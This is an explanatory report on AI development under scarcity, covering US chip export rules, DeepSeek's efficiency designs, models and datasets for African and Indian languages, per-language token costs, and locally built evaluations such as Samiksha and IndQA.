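In November 2026 the BIS (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

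Early reports from China mostly describe delays. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the company. A rival, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of the GLM-5.5 model, and one source expects the new rule to push the release into 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and companies under export controls have reason to stress the harm.

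The same source blames Z.AI's problem partly on the shortage of chips and partly on American companies' defences against distillation. This complicates the claim that scarcity made Chinese developers efficient. Their costs may be low partly because they could learn from expensive American models, and a developer loses that saving when the owner of the stronger model cuts off access.

Z.AI has also reported a result that fits Hicks's theory. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. The new rule was only four days old, so it can't have caused the design, but the earlier controls might have. Over the next year or two, researchers can run a better test by checking whether the companies that lost the most computing power also improved their efficiency fastest.

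The rule also affects countries that are not its main target. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and the stated reason is the risk that the chips will end up in China. All but Singapore are lower-income countries. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian university that wants the same chips has to find a supplier who can get one. If scarcity does encourage efficient methods, Brazil may soon be a less contested example than China. At first, though, Brazilian researchers will probably respond by renting chips from American companies.

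### What other developers took up

In its next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek kept the mixture of experts but removed the four-machine limit. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion, about 3%, on each token. Traffic remained a concern, so the engineers instead divided the experts into small groups, which lets the chips start calculating for one group while the data for the next is still arriving. In general use on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it did with strong existing software.

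DeepSeek now advises chip makers against increasing link speeds without limit. It calculates that, for the larger V4 model, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations a second, and that faster links bring little benefit. DeepSeek itself had to work with slow links, but its advice could affect other developers' models if Nvidia or Huawei followed it.

DeepSeek also replaced the attention method. V4 merges the stored entries for neighbouring tokens, and in some layers it uses only the most relevant merged entries. With a million tokens of text, V4 needs 10% as much memory for these entries as the previous model, V3.2, and 27% as much computation for each new token. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was still three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

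Some developers outside China have adopted V3's design. The French company Mistral AI appears to have followed it closely for Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the code for Mistral's model extends the code for DeepSeek-V3. In India, Sarvam says its 105-billion-parameter model from 2026 uses multi-head latent attention. In the Indian case, a method passed from one lower-income country to another, if China counts as one, without going through an American company.

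The American evidence is mostly about tools for training and running DeepSeek's models. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4*, a page of technical documentation, describes support for the model in the company's training software. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, had it working on Nvidia and AMD chips by late April. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) cites DeepSeek's V2, V3 and V4 papers, but that doesn't establish that AMD used the designs. Meta switched to a mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, four months after V3. That is little time to redesign a model, and Google and Mistral had released models of this type earlier, so Meta could have made the change without DeepSeek.

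OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish enough detail for outsiders to tell whether their best models use any of DeepSeek's methods. RAND expected them to apply DeepSeek's discoveries with far more chips, unless they had already made the same discoveries in private. Their frontier models may therefore use DeepSeek's methods without attribution.

The documented adopters mainly copied the parts of V3 that save money on any chip. V3 also avoided tensor parallelism, but this made sense only because of the H800's slow link, so nobody outside China had reason to copy it.

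## What has come from building with little data and cheap devices?

DeepSeek was short of fast chips, but it had 14.8 trillion tokens of text to train on. Researchers who work on Yoruba or Santali usually lack both computing power and text. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) named this problem in *The Low-Resource Double Bind* after comparing 22 languages. The languages with the least text tended to be spoken in countries where a gigabyte of mobile data costs a large share of a monthly income.

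The usual responses to scarce data and scarce computing conflict. When a language has little text, developers train one large model on many languages, so that it can apply some of what it learned from English to Hausa, for example. When computing is scarce, they make the model smaller.

Ahia and colleagues tested how far translation models trained on little data can be shrunk. They trained models to translate from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German, and pruned them as training went on by deleting the weights closest to zero. Models that lost 50% to 80% of their weights kept at least 95% of their translation quality. At 90% and above, quality fell sharply, most of all for unusual sentences. All the training text came from Jehovah's Witnesses' magazines, and pruning made the models more robust on very different kinds of writing, perhaps because they had memorised less. The models had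 only 60 million parameters, so the result may not hold for today's much larger ones.

### Why small models struggle with many languages

Miranda, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality at the Edge*, surveyed research on multilingual or efficient language models. They found 2,473 papers published since 2021, then set a minimum number of citations, which was 100 for a 2021 paper and three for a 2025 paper. An OpenAI model labelled papers by title and abstract, people corrected the labels, and 232 papers remained. The citation rule probably excluded good work by lesser-known groups, including some in poorer countries.

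About 77% of the survey's 232 papers present methods, 10% release models and the rest describe systems in real use. The survey's overview lists that last group as 12.8%, or 30 papers, but its later analysis lists 36. Even 30 may be too high a count of research on cheap devices. Of the six examples that Miranda and colleagues describe in detail, one is a simulation and three rely on models running on remote servers.

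Few papers address both scarce data and cheap devices. Of the 78 papers that report how many languages they cover, none that focus only on small devices cover more than ten.

The two goals conflict partly because a model stores what it learns in a fixed number of parameters, so each added language leaves less room for the others. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality", and it should affect small models most. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes further training of open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on 20 African languages. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 76.9 to 71.2 on English tests. The paper attributes such losses to forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. More encouragingly, when Yu and colleagues extended a 4-billion-parameter model from 20 African languages to 50, its average score on the original 20 stayed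 at 58.3.

The effect of size is clearer. Before any extra training, the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters averaged 40.3, 54.8 and 60.7 on seven tests in the 20 languages. Good answers in Tigrinya therefore tend to need a larger model, which may not fit on a phone. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs

7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB

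of memory. Phones typically have 6 to 12 GB, according to Miranda and colleagues, whose own figure for such a model, "over 8 GB", is too low. Quantisation reduces the requirement by storing each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same model needs

7 billion × 0.5 bytes = 3.5 GB

This fits comfortably on a 12 GB phone. On a 6 GB phone, it leaves only 2.5 GB for the operating system, other apps and the conversation.

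The model would also be slow. To produce each token, the phone has to read all 3.5 GB from memory, and phones can read 26 to 63 GB a second. That allows at most 7 to 18 tokens a second.

### Why some languages cost more

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces called tokens. A tokeniser trained mostly on English keeps common English words whole and breaks words in other languages into many tokens.

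*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report by the chip maker NVIDIA, includes enough data to compare roughly how many tokens different languages need for the same text. NVIDIA machine-translated English documents into 22 Indian languages and counted the tokens with the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 4. Dividing the output tokens by the input tokens gives about 1.3 tokens of Hindi for each token of English, 2.9 of Odia, 4.9 of Santali and 7.6 of Manipuri. These ratios are approximate, partly because NVIDIA discarded poor translations.

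Suppose an English sentence takes 20 tokens and its Odia translation takes 60. If a company charges $1 per million tokens, a thousand such sentences cost 2 cents in English and 6 cents in Odia. A phone that generates 7 tokens a second would need about three seconds to write the English sentence and nearly nine to write the Odia one. The model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once, so an Odia speaker can give it a document only a third as long. Some researchers call this disadvantage a "token tax", and the people it affects already get worse answers.

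### How developers adapt

Most of the remedies concern training data. Developers can choose languages whose text helps the model learn the others, such as those that share vocabulary, and limit how much text comes from the largest. Yu and colleagues used only about a billion tokens from each language with plenty of text and repeated the text of those with the least. They had only 92 million tokens of Tswana, for example, so they used them four times.

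They also tested adding other kinds of data to the African text. When they trained Gemma 3 12B on ordinary text alone, its score on African-language mathematics problems fell from 24.1 to 23.8. Adding computer code, English mathematics and synthetic data raised it to 30.9. The synthetic data, just over 1% of the mixture, was English material that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had translated into 17 African languages.

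Continuing to train an existing model costs far less than starting again. The largest model that Yu and colleagues adapted has 14 billion parameters, and they trained it on about 25 billion tokens:

6 × (14 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^9) ≈ 2.1 × 10^21 operations.

Eight H100 chips could do this in about eight days. A modestly equipped university in a lower-income country could carry out this kind of research in full, although Yu and colleagues had up to 64 H100s and ran many preliminary tests.

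Anyone who adapts a model inherits its tokeniser, unless they add new words to its vocabulary and train it to use them. Quantisation can also harm some languages more than others. Engineers use a sample of text to decide how to compress a model, and several studies reviewed by Miranda and colleagues found that this sample should include the language the model's users speak.

### Masakhane's datasets

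Developers need text that native speakers have checked to tell whether any of these methods work. Masakhane, the volunteer research network, organised much of this checking for African languages. *Natural Language Processing for African Languages* (Adelani, 2022) describes two of its projects, which covered 21 languages. Coordinators for individual languages supervised people who translated news or marked the names of people, places and organisations in sentences. Because human labelling is expensive, the teams aimed for only about 2,000 sentences per language for name labelling and 2,000 to 5,000 for translation. The Lacuna Fund supported both datasets, so they did not depend entirely on volunteers.

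Even these small datasets were useful. Adelani found that the best way to extend machine translation to new African languages and subjects was to fine-tune a large existing model on a small number of good translations.

The early African models were also tiny by current standards. AfriBERTa, from 2021, was trained on about 109 million tokens, according to *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025). Yu and colleagues used about 240 times as many. Adelani and his collaborators then adapted a multilingual model from Meta to 17 African languages, nine of which it had not been trained on, and it outperformed other multilingual models on those languages. The models that Hussen and colleagues reviewed still supported only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, and three of the 23 writing systems in use there.

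It is hard to say where this work originated. Adelani studied in Nigeria, wrote his dissertation in Germany and now works in Canada, where he helped build AfriqueLLM with Canadian public money and Microsoft computing credits. If origin depends on where people did the work, the models are largely German and Canadian, but African speakers contributed much of the labelled data.

### Current regional models

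India has built much larger regional models. Sarvam AI, the start-up with the largest reported share of India's public chips, released Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B as open models in March 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam releases 30B and 105B LLMs under Apache 2.0* (2026). In *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company says it trained both from scratch in India and made a tokeniser for the country's 22 official languages. Sarvam trained the larger model on 12 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold in California's law.

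Other developers work on a smaller scale. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) presents a model trained from scratch with Tamil as its main language, and describes Param2, which covers 22 Indian languages and English. Developers in high-income Singapore built SEA-LION, which covers Southeast Asian languages, by continuing to train an existing model.

| Model | Languages | Parameters | Approximate memory at 4 bits | Starting point |
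|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Languages Lab | 31 African languages tested | 1 billion | 0.5 GB | Meta's Llama 3.2 |
| Agaram 2.5B | Mainly Tamil | 2.5 billion | 1.3 GB | From scratch |
| AfriqueQwen-14B | 20 African languages | 14 billion | 7 GB | Alibaba's Qwen 3 |
| Param2 | 22 Indian languages and English | 17 billion | 8.5 GB | From scratch |
| Sarvam 30B | 22 Indian languages | 30 billion | 15 GB | From scratch |
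| Sarvam 105B, November version | 22 Indian languages | 105 billion | 65 GB as released | From scratch |

Only the first two would fit easily on a cheap phone. Sarvam 30B is a mixture of experts that uses just 2.4 billion parameters for each token, but the device still has to store all 30 billion. Sarvam demonstrated the model on a MacBook Pro, which few people in rural Odisha own.

Yu and colleagues' best model, AfriqueQwen-14B, averaged 63.6 on the African-language tests, compared with 60.7 for Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is nearly twice its size. AfriqueQwen was far better at mathematics and translation, but Gemma led on four of the seven tests, mostly by small margins. Small margins in these languages deserve caution because Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, found that scores on one of the seven tests were very unstable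 with few examples. They recommend using at least 300.

The African Languages Lab fine-tuned its 1-billion-parameter model to translate. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 15 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. A large gain was likely because they chose a starting model with no explicit training in these languages. It is more telling that the model was competitive with Google Translate in several languages.

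In its March release, Sarvam compared its 105B model with leading companies' models from 2025. The model scored 78.7% on a test of graduate-level science questions, close to the 81.4% of OpenAI's o4-mini, but it fixed only 45% of a set of real software bugs, while o4-mini fixed 68%. On Sarvam's own benchmark of Indian-language answers, with Google's Gemini 3 as the judge, the model won 90% of comparisons.

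In November Sarvam released an upgrade. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's claim that, in its own benchmark tests, the new version performed about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at less than a fifth of the price. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the model's score on Sarvam's measure of Indian-language ability rose from 30.1 to 79.1. The earlier model, which scored 30.1, had won 90% of its comparisons in March, so the two tests evidently measure different things. A model's win rate also depends on which models it is compared with.

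None of these comparisons is with a current frontier model. Flash-Lite is one of Google's light, cheap models, so even matching it would leave Sarvam well below the frontier in general ability. Sarvam's Indian-language skills could still be closer to the frontier, but the published scores don't show whether they are.

Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam plans a model with more than a trillion parameters. The company therefore doesn't seem to regard small models as its future. It would have less reason to build a model this large if it saw scarcity as an advantage.

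### What the large companies took up

NVIDIA provides the clearest evidence of uptake. In October 2026 it added a stage of Indian-language training to Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters. The stage used 100 billion tokens, about a tenth of them either in Indian languages or meant to improve the model's performance in them, and raised scores on five Indian-language tests by 5 to 10 points. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, one of the five was MILU, a test from AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. NVIDIA is also working with AI4Bharat on a larger set of human-checked tests.

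This shows that NVIDIA used Indian work, but only for part of the job. NVIDIA produced most of its new text by translating English documents with Google's Gemma 4, which it could have done without AI4Bharat, though measuring the result would have been harder. Nemotron 3.5 Super is also not a frontier model, so the case does not show that Indian research changed a frontier model.

Google, Meta and Cohere, a Canadian developer, have all released small models that cover many languages. Google's Gemma 3n covers 140 languages and uses about as much memory as a model with 2 billion parameters. Cohere's Tiny Aya covers 70 and has 3.35 billion parameters. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, which turns speech into text, handles more than 1,600. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker argued for models of this kind. Kreutzer and Hooker later worked on Cohere's Aya models and may have brought the idea with them, but their move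 doesn't show why Cohere built Tiny Aya. The idea's origin is also shared, since Ahia was at Masakhane when the three wrote their paper and the other two were already at Google.

Meta's developers collected new speech data with partners from Common Voice, a project of the American Mozilla Foundation that gathers recordings from volunteers. Speakers in lower-income countries could have influenced the model through this data, although Meta itself chose to cover so many languages.

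Demand from richer countries explains small models at least as well as the needs of poorer countries do. People with expensive phones also want assistants that work offline, respond quickly and keep messages private, and companies save money when a small model can do the job. Miranda and colleagues' survey fits this explanation. Of the 29 papers that cover a single language, 25 are only about small devices, and research on compressing models has mostly used English. If the needs of multilingual, poorer countries had driven the work, more of it should cover several languages. Rich-country demand is a weaker explanation for broad language coverage, but companies that want customers in Lagos and Jakarta have their own reasons to provide it.

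Google also employs researchers in India. They built MuRIL, a model for 17 Indian languages described in *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025). In such cases the frontier company has funded the local work from the start, so it doesn't have to adopt it from outside.

Methods and models more often move in the other direction. Sarvam built a translation model for all 22 official Indian languages on Google's Gemma 3 (Google DeepMind, *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*). Wang and colleagues used Meta's model and some of Meta's translation data. Yu and colleagues got their best starting model from Alibaba and synthetic text from OpenAI.

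### Will frontier models overtake regional ones?

General-purpose models may soon do better in regional languages than models built specially for those languages. Yu and colleagues used extra training to raise the average score of Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B on their African-language tests from 31.5 to 54.9. Alibaba's next version, Qwen 3.5 4B, scored 46.0 without that training, achieving more than 60% of the same gain.

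Large companies can also generate the text that regional developers struggle to find. NVIDIA generated 2.8 trillion tokens in Indian languages, far more than it used. It reports that translation took 0.335 GPU-hours per million English tokens after its engineers sped up the process. At that rate, translating the documents into the twelve main languages in their own scripts would take about 455,000 GPU-hours, or more than six years for a group with eight similar chips.

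But extra training still helped the newer Qwen model, raising its score from 46.0 to 57.1. The gain was about half as large as before, so regional developers had less to add. The training did not help with five languages missing from the original training data, including Ewe, Wolof and Luganda. Qwen 3.5 4B averaged 32.3 on them before training on 20 other African languages and 32.0 after. When Yu and colleagues added text in the missing languages, the average rose to 48.6.

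Regional models may also stay in use because they cost less, or because a bank or ministry wants to keep its data on its own machines. The November version of Sarvam's 105B model runs on a single graphics card with 96 GB of memory, a big advantage for an office that can't send records abroad. But Sarvam now also sells access to foreign models, which some critics see as a departure from its original purpose.

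Even if frontier models overtake regional ones, the regional work may have contributed to them. A company that improves its model's Hausa with sentences translated by Masakhane's members owes part of that improvement to them, even if its model makes theirs obsolete. Regional work has less influence under NVIDIA's method, since a machine can translate English text without help from a Hausa speaker. Native speakers are still needed to find mistakes, however, because the Gemma model that translated most of the documents also graded the translations, and NVIDIA acknowledges that the model may have favoured its own work.

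## Do local languages and cultures change how models are trained and tested?

Local languages and cultures have so far changed how models are tested more than how they are trained. Researchers working with people in India and Africa have built tests that reveal failures English tests miss, and OpenAI has built one of its own. There is much less evidence that developers have retrained models because of what such tests found.

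Complaints about AI and culture often combine three separate claims. One is that models know less about some places. *Samiksha*, a large evaluation of chatbots in India by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes a question in Kannada, a language of southern India, about how insurance helps farmers when the rains fail or their animals die. The model explained the general benefits of insurance but left out the Indian government's schemes, who qualifies for them and how to claim.

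Another claim is that models reflect other people's values rather than their users'. Education specialists told Bhat and colleagues that chatbots tend to recommend digital and AI courses for a stable career. A civil-society group from Nagaland, in India's north-east, objected that young people there generally want to move to a bigger city and train in beauty and spa work. The chatbots' advice may have been accurate, but it was based on someone else's idea of a good job.

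Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, found an outsider's view in AI-generated pictures too. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures of people from 16 countries doing activities such as cooking, hiking and working, then measured how closely these resembled baseline pictures on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia and 0.74 for 13 countries in the Global South, where people tended to wear the same clothes whatever they were doing. Some pictures showed Egyptians cooking in pharaohs' headcloths. These results may reflect a lack of information about these countries as much as values, and newer generators may do better.

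The hardest claim to address is that fairness and harm mean different things in different places. India reserves a share of public jobs and university places for historically excluded castes and tribes. A fairness test based on equal treatment would flag a hiring program that used a lower cut-off for those groups, while a test based on India's system might flag a program that didn't. More local data would improve a model's answers about crop insurance, but it wouldn't settle this case, because testers who agreed on every fact could still disagree about what is fair.

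### What other ideas of fairness would change

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), by Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, all at Google, draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indians. The team concluded that standard fairness methods fit India poorly. Those methods mostly check for bias by race and gender and use concepts from American law. They also assume that data describes the population reasonably well, but half of Indians had no internet access at the time, and models learned mostly from data about the rest, typically middle-class men.

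The obvious change to testing is to compare a model's errors across castes and religions as well as between men and women. This would require data on people's caste, which someone could misuse.

A change to training would go deeper. Sambasivan and colleagues draw on B. R. Ambedkar, the leader of India's anti-caste movement, whose idea of justice gave priority to the people whom caste had harmed most. Developers often train a model towards answers that raters prefer on average. Suppose 90% of raters belong to one group and 10% to another, and they score two answers out of 3. The large group gives answer A 3.0 and answer B 2.6. The small group gives A 1.0 and B 2.4. The averages are

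A: 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.80

B: 0.9 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 2.58

so training on the average favours A. An objective that gave priority to the worst-served group would favour B, because 2.4 is higher than 1.0. But the American philosopher John Rawls also argued for giving priority to the worst off. Sambasivan and colleagues regard Ambedkar's thinking as distinct from his, but a developer who adopted this objective could have got it from either man.

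They also warn that fairer outputs alone can be "window dressing" when the people affected are far from those who build the model and have little recourse if it harms them.

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) focuses more on who chooses the objective. Two of the three authors worked at Google's DeepMind. The paper describes three ways to respond to "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and each would lead to a different kind of test. The first replaces Western knowledge as the starting point, so a tester might write a test in Swahili without consulting an English one. The second adds to existing knowledge, so a tester would put Swahili questions alongside the English ones. The third starts from the needs of marginalised people, so a tester would first ask them what the model should be able to do and who would benefit from it. The paper also recommends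 "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre of power learn from those at the margins. None of this specifies a training objective, so it would be hard to tell whether a developer had followed the advice.

Ubuntu, a tradition in southern African philosophy which holds that people become persons through their relationships with others, raises a similar difficulty. Sambasivan and colleagues note that the standards body IEEE has asked how Ubuntu, Buddhist and Shinto ideas might change responsible AI. One possible change is to consider people other than the user. Raters normally judge how well an answer serves the person who asked. If a man asks whether to sell the family's cattle, a relational test would also score whether the answer considers the relatives who depend on the herd, and a relational training objective might include those relatives' ratings. The difficulty is deciding which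 relatives to ask and how much weight to give each one.

### Whose culture counts?

A serious objection to all these proposals is that countries don't have uniform cultures. In the pictures Ghosh and colleagues generated, Indians from oppressed castes looked poor, those from privileged castes looked better off, and Muslims wore religious headgear even in settings where people would often take it off. A developer who corrected the model's picture of "an Indian person" could leave these stereotypes in place. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against reducing the world to "West and the rest".

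Asking local people helps only if testers ask a wide enough range of them. In the pilot for Samiksha, the 15 people who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36, and all but one had studied beyond high school. Testers can recruit more widely, report results for smaller groups and publish disagreements between raters instead of averaging their ratings. But each smaller group needs its own raters, which soon becomes expensive.

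Local norms can also conflict with individual rights. In one of Samiksha's example questions, a patient says she can't speak freely to her gynaecologist because the doctor tells her mother everything. A model that deferred to family authority might advise her to accept this, while a model that put her privacy first would help her find another doctor.

One reply is that some local people, including the patient, also oppose the norm. Ambedkar fought caste from within India, and Sambasivan and colleagues explicitly take an anti-caste position, so paying attention to Indian thought doesn't require deferring to Indian hierarchies. Another reply is that a developer can adapt facts, examples and tone to a place while keeping a few protections, such as medical confidentiality, the same everywhere, though at present the developer still chooses those protections.

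### What a translated test misses

The cheapest way to test a model in a new language is to translate an English test. Because the questions are the same in every language, a lower score in Tamil than in English probably reflects the language. But the questions are still the ones English speakers ask.

Suppose an English health test asks whether it is safe to fast with low blood pressure, and a translator puts the question into Hindi. One of Samiksha's example questions is close to it but refers to Shivratri, a Hindu festival that many people mark with a fast. Some of them go without water, while others allow themselves fruit and milk. The mark schemes might look like this:

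| | Translated question | Local question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Is it safe to fast if I have low blood pressure? | I have low BP. Can I fast for Shivratri? |
| Warns of dizziness and fainting | 1 mark | 1 mark |
| Advises drinking enough | 1 mark | 1 mark |
| Suggests asking a doctor | 1 mark | 1 mark |
| Finds out whether the fast excludes water | Not asked | 1 mark |
| Suggests a milder fast that still counts | Not asked | 1 mark |

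A standard answer that makes the first three points scores 100% on the translated question but 60% on the local one. Its advice to drink enough is also little use to someone whose fast forbids water.

Translating a test also preserves its original choice of topics. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. A test of health knowledge written for Americans might leave out the disease, and no translation of that test would show whether a model can tell an Indian family how to protect themselves when a relative catches it.

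Despite these problems, translation is the usual method. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), a study for Microsoft Research's laboratory in India, examined 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets and covering 219 languages. When each language in each dataset is counted separately, 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% was original and the rest was partly adapted. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest share of original material, which Uppadhyay and colleagues credit to projects such as MasakhaNER, Masakhane's name-labelling dataset.

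Many languages also get very little testing. The ten best-resourced languages typically had tests for 14 of 15 kinds of task, while the 160 with the fewest resources typically had tests for one to three, most often translation or text classification. The paper reports that 36% of languages appear in only one dataset, though its count, 48 of 219, is 22%. If such a dataset leaks into a model's training data, there is no other dataset to check the score against. Leaks are hard to detect because a model may have been trained on the English original of a question but not its translation.

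Safety tests were almost entirely limited to the better-resourced languages. Safety training is often less reliable in low-resource languages because developers rarely do it outside English and a few other major languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### Samiksha

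Samiksha is the most detailed attempt so far to build a test from local questions in India. Three organisations ran it: Karya, an Indian company that pays people for data work; the Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit; and Microsoft Research India. Bhatia and colleagues credit community health workers with helping to build it, but the project's researchers name civil-society organisations and paid data workers in their own accounts, so health workers may have taken part through those organisations.

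*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which covered health. The researchers asked five civil-society organisations what people want to know and what makes an answer good or bad. Native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions, at ₹10 per question. The fees came to about ₹8,100, or under $100, which would rent one H100 chip for 60 hours. Training and checking the writers cost more, but a group with almost no computing power could still afford this kind of research.

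Native speakers and two AI models then scored answers from three chatbots, one of which was the same model as one of the judges. The AI judges' scores correlated moderately with each other (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), but only weakly with the human judges' scores (about 0.13). The human scores aren't necessarily more accurate, since the human judges weren't medical experts and found it hard to tell whether an answer was correct. In the full study, the researchers instead asked them how far they would trust an answer.

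The full study has 23,785 questions on health, law, education and finance in ten Indian languages and Indian English. Bhat and colleagues consulted 14 organisations, tested 17 models and collected about 150,000 human judgements. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5, then one of the strongest models in the world, depended on the method:

| Method | GPT-5 | Top model |
|---|---|---|
| People score one answer at a time | Last of 14 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B |
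| People choose between two answers | 2nd of 14 | Google's Gemma 3 27B |
| AI judges score one answer at a time | 1st of 17 | GPT-5 |
| AI judges choose between two answers | 1st of 14 | GPT-5 |

Bhat and colleagues emphasise the disagreement between people and AI judges, but people's own judgments also differed between scoring single answers and comparing two side by side. The scoring system may be partly responsible. When people scored single answers for content and language, they ticked any problems they noticed, and an answer lost a point for one problem and two points for more. GPT-5's answers tended to be long and full of jargon, which gave people more problems to tick. In side-by-side comparisons, the same length may have looked like thoroughness. Only 0.25 points on a three-point scale separated GPT-5 from the winner. These results don't establish that GPT-5 was the worst of these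 models for Indians, and OpenAI has since replaced it with much stronger ones.

The results on local knowledge are easier to interpret. Of the four qualities people scored, local relevance differed most between the best and worst models. In direct comparisons, people said both answers were bad 24% of the time and both were good less than 1% of the time. Some answers failed because the model guessed the wrong country. When asked in Bengali about paying an electricity bill online, one model recommended bKash and Nagad, which are Bangladeshi services. The guess was reasonable, since the researchers hadn't told the models where the user lived and more people speak Bengali in Bangladesh than in India, but it would have been better to ask for the user's country first.

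### IndQA and the African benchmarks

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a very different test, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages on ten subjects, including food, law, religion and sport. The 261 people who worked on it included a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a historian of Bengal, so the questions depend more on expertise than Samiksha's do. For each question, the experts listed what a good answer should include or avoid and gave each item points. An AI model then checks the answer against the list, which is easier than what Samiksha's AI judges had to do because an expert has already decided what matters.

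OpenAI kept only the IndQA questions that most of its own best models had failed. GPT-5 scored below 40%, according to Parameter, a technology site, but that score is a poor guide to how often the model would fail an ordinary Indian user. The selection may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against other companies'. Because each language has different questions, IndQA scores can't show whether a model is better at Odia than at Tamil.

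African benchmarks cover more languages. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) reports that AfroBench tests models in 64 African languages and that OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best closed model in the original study, averaged 59%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the score is mainly useful as a baseline. Marivate counts 2,144 languages on the continent, and the 64 in AfroBench are among the better resourced.

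AfriMed-QA, a medical test for AI models made with African medical schools, is closer to local needs than an American exam. One question, quoted by Bhat and colleagues, describes a pregnant woman "in rural Africa" with severe abdominal pain and asks for causes specific to the African healthcare context. That setting is still broad, since clinics in rural Senegal and rural Lesotho see different diseases and stock different drugs.

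### Who will judge the answers?

Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, argues that the shortage of people able to judge models is now a bigger constraint than the technology. A literate speaker can check in a few seconds whether a program has labelled a name correctly, but judging whether a long answer about contraception is accurate, natural and tactful in Tswana takes someone who knows the language, the culture and some medicine. His paper is a selective review that draws on his own experience in African language research, and it doesn't estimate how many people can do this.

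Samiksha's 150,000 human judgements come to about 13,600 per language. Matching that in AfroBench's 64 languages would take about 870,000 judgements. At the pilot's rate of ₹20 each, the fees would be roughly $210,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. If Marivate is right, finding, training and keeping the people would be harder.

One way to need fewer judgements is to choose questions more carefully. Item response theory, which examiners developed for school and university tests, estimates the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

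P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a strong model with θ = 1, a weak one with θ = −1 and a question with b = 0. If a is 2, the strong model succeeds 88% of the time and the weak one 12%. If a is 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, and a human judge's time is largely wasted. The catch, as Marivate points out, is that researchers need plenty of human judgements to estimate a and b in the first place, and the languages with the fewest judges don't have them.

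AI judges, the other obvious substitute, are probably least reliable in the same languages because they learned from the same unbalanced data as the models they judge.

### What developers did with the tests

IndQA is a clear case of a frontier developer adding a test that depends on local knowledge. OpenAI says it started with India because about a billion people there don't use English as their main language and the country is ChatGPT's second-largest market. Demand from Indian customers therefore explains the decision at least as well as Indian research does, although Indian experts decided what the test contains.

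OpenAI also reports that its models have improved significantly on Indian languages, as measured by IndQA. But it compared models released before the test came out, so the test can't have caused the improvement. In the announcement, OpenAI presents IndQA as a guide for future work and doesn't mention any change to training data or methods.

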